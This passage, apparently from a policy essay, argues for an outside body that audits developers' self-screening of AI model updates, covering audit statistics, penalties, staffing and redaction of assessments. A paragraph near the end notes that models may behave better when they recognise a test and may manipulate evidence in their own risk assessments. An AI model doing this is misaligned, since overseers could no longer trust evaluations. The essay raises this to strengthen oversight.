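Auditors also have to recognise the error. If they recognise only half of the wrong decisions they examine, the probability of finding one falls from 96% to about 79%, and they would need about 62 audits to restore it. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, 30 audits have a 26% chance of finding one, even if auditors recognise every error they examine. A developer with 30 clean audits could still have an error rate of almost 10%, so it shouldn't cite them as proof that its screening is sound.

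Thirty audits can be useful even though measuring the rate of serious hazards would take thousands. Auditors look for wrong decisions, such as one that ignored a bad result or missed a trigger that the update had met. Most of these mistakes will turn out to be harmless, but a developer that makes many of them will probably miss a serious hazard eventually.

At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 million per full review, 30 audits repeating the full review would cost $60 million. If an auditor could check the written reasons and rerun the light-touch tests for $100,000, 62 audits would cost $6.2 million. But however many cheap audits the body does, they will miss any danger that the light-touch tests can't detect. It would make sense to do mostly cheap audits and give a few randomly chosen updates the full review.

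Audits won't change much unless a bad result has consequences. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by skipping a review it should have done. If the body audits one decision in ten and recognises half of the errors, the developer has a 5% chance of getting caught. To remove the financial temptation, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, forty times California's maximum. A better penalty might be to suspend the developer's right to screen its own updates for six months, which would cost a fast-moving company a great deal and wouldn't require anyone to calculate a fine.

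### Pace, expertise and confidentiality

A rough calculation suggests that an outside body with about eight staff could keep up with developers' updates, though developers may say they release them too often. Suppose ten developers each send 100 notices a year and the automatic categories settle 800 of the 1,000. Reading the remaining 200 at three working days each would take 600 days. Calling in 40 updates and spending ten days on each would take another 400. Five people who each work 200 days a year could do all of this, and three more could do 60 ten-day audits. These figures are guesses, but even if the workload were ten times larger, the body would need only about 80 people.

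Finding even eight suitable people might be difficult. METR's list of assessments of particular models has nothing between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI released versions 5.2 to 5.5 in the meantime. METR did other work in those months, but one small nonprofit can't assess every release.

Screeners also need to understand more than the models themselves. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. The best answer to the shortage of experts is to save them for the decisions that need them. Checking a one-page comparison takes much less expert time than running a full review, and a single body working across several companies would learn from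 all of them. A levy on developers could pay its staff, as long as the developers had no say in who screened them.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could have helped other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's reasoning.

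This would be less of a problem for a body with the power to decide, because its decision would take effect whether or not the public could see all the evidence. Its staff would need to see all of it, perhaps on the company's premises and devices to reduce the risk of theft. They would publish the decision, the main reasons for it and a description of anything they had left out. The body could also adopt one of Apollo's terms at OpenAI, under which the company can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

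According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. That delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit. Knowing that the body has called in an update for review would help attackers very little, so the body could publish that decision immediately.

Even with full access, it may be unclear whether an update needs a new review. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. An independent body would sometimes get such cases wrong too, but it would lose nothing by admitting doubt, whereas a developer that does so may have to postpone a release.

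### How a model differs from a quarry

A developer can usually withdraw a bad update, while a company can't restore a hillside it has dug away. This is a good reason to screen most model updates more lightly than buildings, especially if the developer releases them to a small share of users first. But withdrawing an update may not undo the harm it caused. The protocol therefore requires a full review before a developer publishes a model's weights, even if the model has barely changed.

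Screening mistakes are also easier to study in software. A developer can keep an exact copy of every version, so an auditor could fully review an exempted update a year later, using better tests than anyone had at the time. Environmental agencies have never been able to check their exemptions this way, because nobody can survey the undisturbed site after a company has dug a quarry there. This is partly why the agencies' true error rate is unknown. AI developers would have to keep the old versions and the settings around them, but storage is cheap compared with training.

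In other ways, a model is harder to screen than a physical project such as a quarry. It may behave better when it recognises a test. It might also help to write its own assessment, a problem environmental authorities rarely face. AI developers already use models in much of their research, and Anthropic anticipates in its policy that models may one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

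The largest difference may be that a quarry has neighbours who know where the wells are, can see the lorries, and have a strong reason to read the council's decision and object to it. Much of the case law on environmental screening exists because people like Kenyon and Mellor objected. The people a dangerous model might harm could live anywhere, and most of them will never hear of the update. An AI screening body should therefore expect few useful petitions from the public, and would have to rely much more on its own call-ins and random audits.
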